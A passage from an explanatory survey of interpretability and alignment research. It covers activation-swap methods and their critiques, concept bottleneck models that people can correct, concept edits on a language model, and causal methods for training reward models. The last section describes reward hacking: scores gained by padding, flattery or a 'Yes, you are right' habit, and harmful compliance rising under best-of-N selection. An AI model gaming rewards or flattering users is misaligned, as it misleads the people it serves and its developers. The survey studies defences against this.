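| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the layer, most of the effect depends on activations that the output weights ignore. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when its ignored part is removed, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as a real finding. They therefore conclude only that a successful swap isn't enough to show that a direction is part of the normal mechanism, not that DAS is useless.

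In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test. They apply it to h3, which everyone agrees is a correct direction in the small network. Removing the ignored part changes the swap's result from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject h3 too. However, their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it. With rescaling, h3 gives 5 again and passes, but so does the mixture of h1 and h2, because only one direction in this network can affect the single output. The test therefore can't distinguish h3 from the mixture in this network, even when done properly. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the internal numbers can turn h3 into the mixture and the mixture into h3. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to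 mix different components of the model.

Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and DAS has reached about 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The −8% for the whole layer is more informative. Swapping everything in the layer did not push the model towards the other name at all, so the 46.7% is hard to read as the layer's normal contribution.

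### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that if we split a set of activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole set. So swapping one part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole set only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2, swapping the rest of the layer would have to move the output back by about 55 points. In the network that computes 3x + 2, swapping H2 alone moves the output by 5 for each unit of x, but swapping all three numbers moves it by only 3, because swapping H3 moves it in the opposite direction.

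The usual DAS objective favours such parts because cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the required answer. In a small Qwen model that classified film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. At some places inside the networks, training with the usual objective produced a strong effect where swapping everything had no significant effect.

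Interchange intervention accuracy only records whether the answer changed, so it can hide the excess. Whole swaps can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier evidence that disrupting one component of a language model can cause normally inactive ones to take over. A whole swap with no effect is therefore good evidence against a claimed mechanism, but not proof that the component does nothing.

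### Mappings that can fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear mapping. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some information in networks may not be stored linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

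- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer can take values that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible enough mapping can identify each input from its distinct activations, then substitute whatever activations make the rest of the network give the required answer. In effect, the mapping itself carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

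Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find such mappings. On the task with two names, a non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also fitted the algorithm to trained models of 31 and 70 million weights, which couldn't do the task. With a linear mapping, the score in a 410-million-weight model rose roughly as the model got better at the task. They find this suggestive, but say they can't use it to formally justify preferring linear mappings. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

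The non-linear mappings generalised to new sentences, so an ordinary held-out test is less reassuring than it sounds. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the mapping's training data. A mapping that had found how the model represents the order of names should have worked with any names. On the task with two pairs of objects, none of the mappings could in practice match the network to an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues put this down to the size of the mapping they used.

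This objection is much less damaging to IIT with a mapping chosen in advance. If the first 50 activations in layer 3 must hold a variable, the mapping has no adjustable parts that could do the computation, so any success must come from the network itself. Even then, a perfect score supports an algorithm but doesn't rule out others. As Sutter and colleagues note, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several different algorithms can align with the same network.

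### Activations the network never produces

A swap combines activations from two inputs, and the result may be one that no single input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Swapping one coordinate between the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. In real language models, they found that activations from DAS and two other common methods were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

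Such divergence isn't always a fault. The training step that repaired the small network in the previous section used a combination that no input produces, and IIT teaches a network something new partly because it tests such combinations. Whether divergence matters depends on how it affects the rest of the network and on what the researcher is claiming.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to many claims if it lies in the *null space* of the next computation, meaning the set of changes that don't affect its result. For a weight matrix W, these are the changes v for which W·v = 0, so that W·(h + v) = W·h. An example adapted from theirs shows both harmless and harmful cases. A network's output is

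y = h1 − h2 + ½·h3 + ½·h4

and its decision depends on whether y is positive. On all natural inputs, h1 and h2 are equal, so they cancel and the decision depends on h3 and h4.

| Activations (h1, h2, h3, h4) | y |
|---|---|
| Base: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Source: (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Base with h3 and h4 from the source: (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source: (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |
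| Base with only h2 from the source: (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |

Swapping h1 and h2 together adds (2, 2, 0, 0), which is in the null space because 2 − 2 = 0, so the output doesn't change even if no natural input gives (3, 3, 1, 1). On natural inputs h2 has no net effect, because h1 cancels it. Swapping h2 alone breaks that balance, which flips the decision and gives y exactly the source's value. A researcher who expected h2 to carry the decision would count this as a success, even though the effect appears only when the swap breaks the balance.

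Grant and colleagues note that exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in real networks. In another of their examples, which doesn't involve cancellation, an intervention changes the answer by activating a neuron that is inactive for every natural input. The same intervention can look correct in one context and produce an unrelated answer in another. Even a null-space change can undermine some claims. For example, swapping h1 and h2 together would mislead someone trying to measure how much h1 contributes on its own.

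### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues use a *counterfactual latent loss*. It compares the activations after a swap with natural activations from inputs for which the causal model's variables already have the intended values. In the earlier addition example, the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. After the swap, the network should hold 9 as the sum of the first two numbers and 3 as the third number. Inputs such as 4, 5, 3 and 2, 7, 3 produce those values naturally, so the target is the average of their activations. With ĥ for the activations after the swap and h* for this average, the loss is:

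counterfactual latent loss = ½·‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term is small when the two are close together, and the second decreases as their directions align. Grant and colleagues weight this loss and add it to the DAS loss. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the mapping.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The dataset contained few inputs with the right combinations of values, so the experiment required generating more. Generating them would be harder for a task without a program that specifies which values each input should produce.

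They also tested a version that compares only the activations mapped to causal variables, using it in place of the DAS loss. The data were artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions.

| Loss used to learn the mapping | Distance from natural activations | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 99.88% |

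The distance fell by more than three quarters, but accuracy was already close to perfect. A better reason to use the loss is that its mappings also worked better on groups of classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those groups. The runs used different losses, though, so the correlation doesn't show that distance caused the variation. The loss also reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small remaining distance could still activate a hidden route.

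### What a sound report includes

Researchers who report high interchange intervention accuracy should specify the mapping and how they chose it. A mapping fixed before training needs the least justification. If they searched for the mapping, they should restrict the search, usually to linear mappings, and repeat it on an untrained network of the same design. A similar score on the untrained network would mean that the search could have produced the result by itself.

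The test pairs should be new in a way that matters to the claim. For the task with two names, they should use new names as well as new sentences. The report should give the number of pairs and the score a network would get if swaps never changed its answer.

Researchers should also swap the unmapped activations and report how often the answer changes. If the causal model covers the whole task, the answer should hardly ever change. If it covers only part of the task, they need to say what other information those activations are supposed to carry. For a learned direction, they should report the effect of swapping all the activations at the same place, preferably measuring the change in the output's strength as well as in the final answer.

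Finally, the report should compare the distance between swapped and natural activations with the distance between two natural samples. If the swapped activations are further away, Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether this matters by estimating the nearest natural activations, subtracting them from the swapped ones, and adding the difference to the activations of many other inputs. If the outputs don't change, the divergence is probably harmless, though it could still have an effect in contexts that weren't tested.

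## Can people correct a model through the concepts it uses?

An activation swap takes the new value from a second input. A doctor who notices that a model has misread an X-ray would rather type in the right value, and *concept bottleneck models* make this possible. They first predict a list of named concepts, such as the size of a bone spur, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone.

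Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept, and train on examples that have labels for both the concepts and the answer. Let g be the part of the network that turns an input x into concepts, and f the part that turns concepts into an answer. The joint loss is:

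total loss = Σ [ Loss( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σ_j Loss( g_j(x), c_j ) ]

Here y is the correct answer and c_j is the true value of concept j. As λ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary training. A very large λ amounts to *sequential* training, which fits g to the concepts and then fits f to g's predictions. Koh and colleagues also tried *independent* training, in which f learns from the true concepts instead.

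Suppose f computes the severity of arthritis as 0.6·(joint narrowing) + 0.8·(bone spur). For one X-ray, g predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for the spur, so the predicted severity is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.6.

This correction is an intervention on the model, not on the patient, so it can improve the prediction even when a concept such as swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

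### The original results

Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays, with 10 concepts and a severity score from 0 to 3, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training method | Knee severity, root mean squared error | Bird species, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
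| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by at least 2.4 points. It did reduce errors when a spurious feature changed between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

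Replacing predicted concepts with their labels simulates corrections by an expert. Replacing just two concepts per X-ray cut the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, partly because the groups were corrected in random order. The bird results are also optimistic, since the simulation assumes that the expert never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike.

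### When the right value makes the answer worse

Corrections don't always help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts in a jointly trained knee model (λ = 0.01) with their true values, its error rose slightly. A likely reason is *leakage*, in which the predicted value for a concept also carries other information about the answer.

For example, let S be +1 if an X-ray shows a bone spur and −1 if it doesn't, and let Z be the same for a sign of arthritis that isn't on the concept list. S and Z are independent, and the severity is S + Z. The model computes a single concept value, S + k·Z, and outputs it as its answer. The squared error is (1 − k)² for the answer and k² for the concept. Training minimises (1 − k)² + λk², where λ is the weight on the concept error, so k = 1/(1 + λ).

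| λ | k | Answer error before correction | After replacing the concept value with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 |

With a small λ, the model passes Z through the slot for the spur, so correcting the slot's value deletes Z. The correction still helps when the model has misread the spur, because the error falls from about 4 to 1. But overwriting the value on every X-ray lowers the average error only if the model misreads the spur on more than about a quarter of them.

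Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) saw a similar failure on artificial data in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. They fitted a bottleneck on top of an already trained network, using a concept list that left out part of what determined the answer. Correcting the concept values made the model's final predictions worse, which they suggest may be due to leakage.

Another problem is that sequential and joint training fit f to predicted concepts, which have a different distribution from the true values that an expert enters. Independent training avoids this mismatch. On the knee X-rays, it gave the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, but without corrections it did slightly worse than the other two methods.

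Finally, a plain bottleneck treats the concepts as unrelated. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from smoking and various health conditions. If someone corrects "smoker" from no to yes, the predicted health conditions stay the same, although smoking affects them, so the user has to correct each one separately.

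### Simulating corrections during training

In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) argue that bottlenecks respond unreliably to corrections because they are trained without any. Their model, IntCEM, has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. If the predicted probability of a white wing is 0.3, the mixture is 30% "present" and 70% "absent". When a user confirms that the wing is white, the model uses only the "present" vector.

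At each training step, the procedure corrects each concept with probability 25%, then makes T further corrections (at most six) and compares the answers before and after them:

answer loss = ( loss before + γ^T · loss after ) / ( 1 + γ^T )

With γ = 1.1 and T = 5, a mistake after the corrections counts 1.6 times as much as one before them. Another term, added to the usual concept loss, trains a small network to choose which concept to ask the expert about next. Its target is the concept whose correction would most increase the probability of the right answer. Training can use this target because the labels are known.

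Correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised IntCEM's accuracy by about 10% on the bird images and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. After many corrections in random order, IntCEM was more accurate than the same architecture without this training, even when that model received the most helpful correction at every step.

The gain comes with a loss of interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in IntCEM than in the other bottlenecks. A correction only selects one of two vectors that the network computes from the image, so it doesn't remove any extra information they contain. The researchers suggest that leakage may be healthy in a model that can use it. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but the label "white wing" then no longer describes everything in the vector that affects the answer. They also warn that IntCEM responds more strongly to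 malicious corrections.

### Making an ordinary network correctable

Laguna and colleagues start from a finished network and a small set of examples with concept labels. They train a probe to read the concepts from the activations z of one layer. To make a correction, they look for new activations z′ that minimise

λ · (mismatch between the probe's reading of z′ and the corrected concepts) + (distance from z to z′)

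and run the rest of the network on z′. If both terms are squared distances and the probe reads one concept along a direction of length 1, the edit moves the reading λ/(1 + λ) of the way to the corrected value. With λ = 9, for example, a reading of 0 that should be 1 becomes 0.9.

The network may ignore the direction that the probe found, as Xun's steering experiments on Pythia showed. Laguna and colleagues had this problem with chest X-rays, where edits to the original network didn't improve its answers. They therefore fine-tuned it with

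total loss = (1 − β) · answer loss + β · answer loss after the edit

In their experiments, they set β to 1 and trained only the layers after z to keep the probe's input activations unchanged. Corrections then improved the answers, and the corrected network outperformed a concept bottleneck given the same corrections. Because training forced the later layers to use the probe's directions, this success doesn't show whether the original network used them.

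The X-ray test was also fairly easy. The model had to say whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 other attributes from the same radiologists' reports, such as fractures. An expert who fills in those attributes is already telling the model much of the answer. The method's need for few labels is a stronger point in its favour. On artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues used only 0.5% of their original set of labelled examples.

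### Corrections that spread to other concepts

Dominici and colleagues connect the concepts and the answer in a graph, so that correcting one variable updates those that depend on it. Their model predicts every variable twice, first from the input and then with the help of the variables that point to it in the graph. The loss is:

total loss = loss of the first predictions + λ1 · (loss of the second predictions, given the true values of the other variables) + λ2 · (loop penalty)

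The middle term simulates corrections, and Dominici and colleagues also use the true values in that term to reduce leakage. The loop penalty is zero when the arrows form no loops, and positive if, say, smoking affects bronchitis and bronchitis affects smoking. The model learns each arrow's strength together with its other weights.

On CelebA, seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points. Plain bottlenecks achieved a similar gain only after corrections to every concept.

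The graph describes how the model makes inferences, which may not match how the world works. In one example, Dominici and colleagues set "wearing lipstick" to true, and the model changed "not attractive" to "attractive". Correcting one variable can therefore change others in ways that reflect biases in the training data.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to make the graph match real causes. An algorithm searches the data for links, and a language model with access to relevant documents then sets the direction of the unresolved links or removes them as spurious. The training loss adds up the ordinary losses for predicting each variable from its direct causes in the graph. It has no extra penalty, so the causal assumption is in the model's structure. Each variable with causes in the graph is a weighted sum of them, and a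 small network sets the weights for each input.

De Felice and colleagues report that this model gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than the other bottlenecks they tried. In one test, odd digits were green in training and even digits were green at test time. At first, every model failed to tell odd from even. When the experimenters supplied the true digit, the causal model improved the most, reaching about 90% accuracy, because the language model had removed the arrow between colour and oddness.

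The method depends on an accurate graph, because each wrong arrow can make a correction change something it shouldn't. The procedure made 1 mistake on a small medical network with 8 true arrows and 22 mistakes on a weather-forecasting network with 66 arrows.

A graph also lets a user block one variable's influence on another. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule in which attractiveness affects the decision only through a biased "qualified" variable. When they fixed "qualified", the effect of the "attractive" concept on hiring fell to exactly 0. This follows from the design, since no other path in the graph links the two. In a plain linear bottleneck, where every concept affects the answer directly, the effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%. The zero holds only for changes to the concept, however, and a different face in the photograph could still affect the decision because the model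 also uses the photograph to set its weights.

### Accuracy without corrections

The repaired models are generally about as accurate as ordinary networks when nobody corrects them. In the table, a ranking score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The IntCEM rows give results for its best setting, and the table shows only the best plain bottleneck where there were several.

| Model | Task | Ordinary network | Plain bottleneck | Repaired model |
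|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntCEM | Bird species | not given | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| IntCEM | CelebA, 256 classes | not given | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuned network | Chest X-rays, ranking score | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.808 |
| Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuned network | CIFAR-10 images, ranking score | 0.879 | not given | 0.873 |
| Dominici and colleagues' graph model | CelebA, all variables | 79.6% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
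| Dominici and colleagues' graph model | CIFAR-10 images, all variables | 94.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| De Felice and colleagues' graph model | CelebA, one attribute | 75.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| De Felice and colleagues' graph model | Birds, one made-up attribute | 60.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |

IntCEM's training makes its concept predictions somewhat less accurate. On the bird task, the ranking score for concepts was 0.896 with the setting that most strongly favours large gains from few corrections, compared with 0.945 for the same architecture without the new training.

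These models keep their accuracy partly by using information that the named concepts don't capture. IntCEM and Dominici and colleagues' model carry it in the concept vectors, and De Felice and colleagues' model carries it in the weights. When De Felice and colleagues deleted several concepts from a medical dataset, a plain bottleneck's score fell from about 63% to 53%, while their own model still scored 60.5%. The extra information helps when the concept list is incomplete, but it also means that the listed concepts don't fully explain the answer.

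### Language models with concept layers

People can list the concepts that matter for birds or knees, but not for everything a language model might write about. The company Guide Labs automated the listing of concepts for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator then labelled over 1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

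The concept layer sits just before the output. The score for each candidate word is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts, an unnamed part that covers whatever the list misses, and a remainder. A user steers the model by raising or lowering a concept, which works only to the extent that the named concepts carry the relevant information. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier design with a penalty that pushes the unnamed part to be perpendicular to the named concepts. But perpendicular directions can still carry the same information. For example, a named concept and a direction in the unnamed part may both become active whenever a text mentions an emergency.

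The accuracy figures come from the developers. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports accuracy within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. Madsen and colleagues report an average benchmark score within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the other models also had more training. Madsen and colleagues' comparison of smaller models with and without the layer is more informative. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the layer reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale, and the share of each prediction that went through concepts increased.

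Guide Labs has also published demonstrations of concept edits. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how to add, remove and combine concepts while the model runs. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) shows how to identify the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppress them.

An outside test was much less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B short patient cases written by physicians. Of these cases, 132 described a hazard such as an overdose, and the model detected the hazard in 47. Basu and colleagues then edited the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

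| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Detected hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set near the top of their range in detected cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Every edit lost more detections than it gained, and editing hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the concept layer contributing very little to the output, since 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01.

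If so, it is strange that setting a few concepts to 0 changed the result for 42 of the 132 hazards. The model chose words partly at random in the unedited runs, so many results might have changed in a second run without any edit, and Basu and colleagues don't list such a run among their conditions. The 20 hazard concepts may also have had little to do with hazards, because their activations differed by an average of only 0.002 between detected and missed cases. Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, although Guide Labs built it from general text. The experiment gives no sign that concept edits can fix this model's medical errors, but a fairer test would edit concepts that are clearly active and relevant, and compare the results with repeated unedited runs.

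## Can causal assumptions stop training from rewarding the wrong thing?

Editing a concept changes what a finished model does, but developers have a broader influence on a language model during training, when they reward some outputs more than others. The rewards often come from a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. If the scores are wrong, training can lead to *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward in a way the developers wouldn't want. Causal assumptions can help developers train the reward model, or decide which consequences of an agent's actions should count towards its reward.

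### How a reward model comes to favour length

Most reward models use a formula that turns the gap Δ between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Training minimises −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and σ(Δ) is the predicted probability that the preferred answer is the better one. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693.

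Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that ignores the content and scores the longer answer in each pair 0.85 higher has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 if it scored both answers equally, so training will teach the model to use length. This does little harm while the model only predicts people's choices. But when developers use its scores to train another model or to pick the best of several answers, padding can raise an answer's score without improving the answer.

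People may choose longer answers because those answers contain more useful material, or simply because they like length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents the second possibility as an arrow from length directly to the preference label in a causal diagram. If people do like length itself, collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help, because a reward model that favours length predicts them correctly.

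### Editing the qualities that should count

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, introduces Crome, which trains a reward model on edited answers. Its causal graph has two kinds of attribute:

- answer → causal attributes, such as accuracy → true reward
- answer → spurious attributes, such as length

In the causal graph, the true reward also depends on the question, but the spurious attributes have no direct effect on it. Srivastava and colleagues assume that if other people wrote and judged the answers, accuracy would still make an answer better, but the link between length and preference might change. Crome requires a list of only the causal attributes, which are usually few. There may be many spurious attributes, including some that nobody has identified.

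Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, makes the list and the edits. In one example, the task is to make a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the preferred answer less accurate, it writes that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter. To improve the rejected answer, it adds that the gases trap heat. Each edited answer forms a pair with its original, and the direction of the edit determines which should score higher.

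To degrade conciseness, Gemini pads the answer with repetition, so in this example Crome trains the reward model directly against padding. The developer doesn't have to identify length as a problem, but only because Gemini has in effect done so.

Editing one attribute of an answer can also change others. Making an answer clearer, for example, often makes it longer. Crome therefore adds tied pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. If the question is how to boil an egg, two tables about global warming are equally useless, so a difference in their length or layout shouldn't affect their scores.

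The total loss combines the two kinds of pair:

total loss = Σ −log σ(Δ) + λ · Σ −½·[ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The first sum covers the original and edited pairs, and the second covers the ties. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. (Their printed formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward large gaps, but they describe the term as pushing the gap towards 0.)

| Gap between the scores | Loss if people prefer the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the pair is a tie |
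|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 2.018 |

A tie counts as half a win for each answer. Suppose the training data are one ordinary pair and one tied pair, and the only difference the model can detect in either is that one answer has bullet points. If people preferred the bulleted answer in the ordinary pair, the model's best prediction is that bulleted answers win 75% of the time, the average of 1 and 0.5, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. The tie weakens the model's preference for bullets, but the preference disappears only if the model finds something else, such as accuracy, that explains the ordinary pair.

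Both answers in the tied pairs are irrelevant, so a reward model could also learn to ignore bullet points in irrelevant answers and still reward them in relevant ones. To avoid this, Srivastava and colleagues tried another kind of tie, in which Gemini rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one but keeps the worse answer's style. That version did best on reWordBench, which mostly changes the wording or format of answers without changing their meaning. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, the standard benchmark. Every version with ties did better than edited pairs alone.

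### How much Crome improves the scores

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 pairs of answers. They kept only the edited pairs and ties that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that mixes in answers to other questions but doesn't edit particular attributes. The table shows how often (in %) each picked the better answer on RewardBench when built on Gemma-2-9B.

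| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

Most of the improvement over RRM is in safety and reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only from 82.04% to 83.15%, and accuracy on hard chat questions fell by 3 points. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the average rose from 66.23% to 70.69%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 2 points.

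These reward models take two answers together as input and pick one. Crome's gain was smaller when Gemma-2-9B scored each answer separately, as in the formula above. The average rose from 83.46% to 85.46%, but both chat categories got worse.

Crome was slightly less accurate than RRM on new pairs from the same source as the training data (74.02% against 75.20%), but much more accurate on reWordBench (72.71% against 64.68%). We should expect this from a model that relies less on spurious features, since those features still help on familiar data.

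Some of the improvement may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes a good answer rather than from the causal design. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to make the list and the edits, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They reasonably see the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works, but the quality of the editing model clearly matters too.

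They also tested *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared Crome's choice with RRM's.

| N | Crome's choice better | RRM's choice better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.03% | 14.13% | 57.84% |
| 32 | 45.46% | 22.01% | 32.53% |

In both cases, Crome won about twice as often as it lost. Its lead was larger at N = 32 because there were fewer ties.

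The results for harmful requests are less reassuring, because giving either reward model more answers to choose from made the chosen answer more likely to comply. With N = 2 answers, the chosen answer complied 32.18% of the time under Crome and 32.47% under RRM. With N = 32, the rates were 39.39% and 41.70%. Crome complied less often than RRM in both cases, and it refused harmless requests about as rarely.

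Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem about why edited pairs should work. If an edit changes one causal attribute and no spurious ones, the spurious attributes can't explain the difference in reward. The error in the learned reward then depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. The theorem assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward depends only on individual causal attributes and pairs of them, and that the edits are perfect. Crome includes tied pairs because real edits do change spurious attributes, so the theorem describes a case in which the ties would hardly be needed.

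### Penalising a named attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't edit answers at all. The developer names a spurious attribute, such as length, and sorts the answers into bins by it. The training loss then includes a penalty for any difference between the distributions of scores in different bins:

total loss = preference loss + λ · Σ (distance between the score distributions of two bins)

The sum runs over all pairs of bins. This extends the independence penalty of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. Independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and enforcing it can also penalise a good reward model if long answers are correct more often. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with each other and rejected answers only with each other.

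In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions in which the user suggests an answer. In 80% of the training pairs, the preferred response began "Yes, you are right." They then sampled 50 responses to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the simple penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the experiment tests whether training can remove a verbal habit, not whether the model will disagree with a user who is wrong. The measure is also lenient, because a question with the phrase in 49 of its 50 responses doesn't count.

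It is hard to predict which version of the penalty will work better. When every positive restaurant review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the spurious link, and accuracy was at least 97%. On film reviews altered in the same way, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy from about 74% to about 60%, while the simple penalty raised it to about 88%.

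### Reconstructing the question from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that an answer has two independent causes: what the question asks for, and everything else, such as a habit of flattery. It should therefore be possible to reconstruct the question from a good answer, and padding shouldn't help. They use neither edited answers nor a named spurious attribute.

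They collected four answers to each of 20,000 questions and trained a small decoder to predict a language model's internal representation of the question from its representation of an answer. The decoder's error s shows how poorly an answer reflects its question. The reward model then minimises:

−log σ( (r_p − r_r) + k · (s_p − s_r) )

Here r is the score, p and r mark the preferred and rejected answers, and k sets how much the error counts. The best solution is the ordinary reward minus k·s. For example, if the ordinary reward gap is 1 and k·s is 0.5 lower for the preferred answer, the new gap is 1.5.

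The decoder had a lower error on an original answer than on a padded or flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but its error distinguished the answers people preferred from those they rejected no better than chance. The error therefore shows whether an answer stays on the question, but not whether the answer is good. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a false answer on the right topic can score well.

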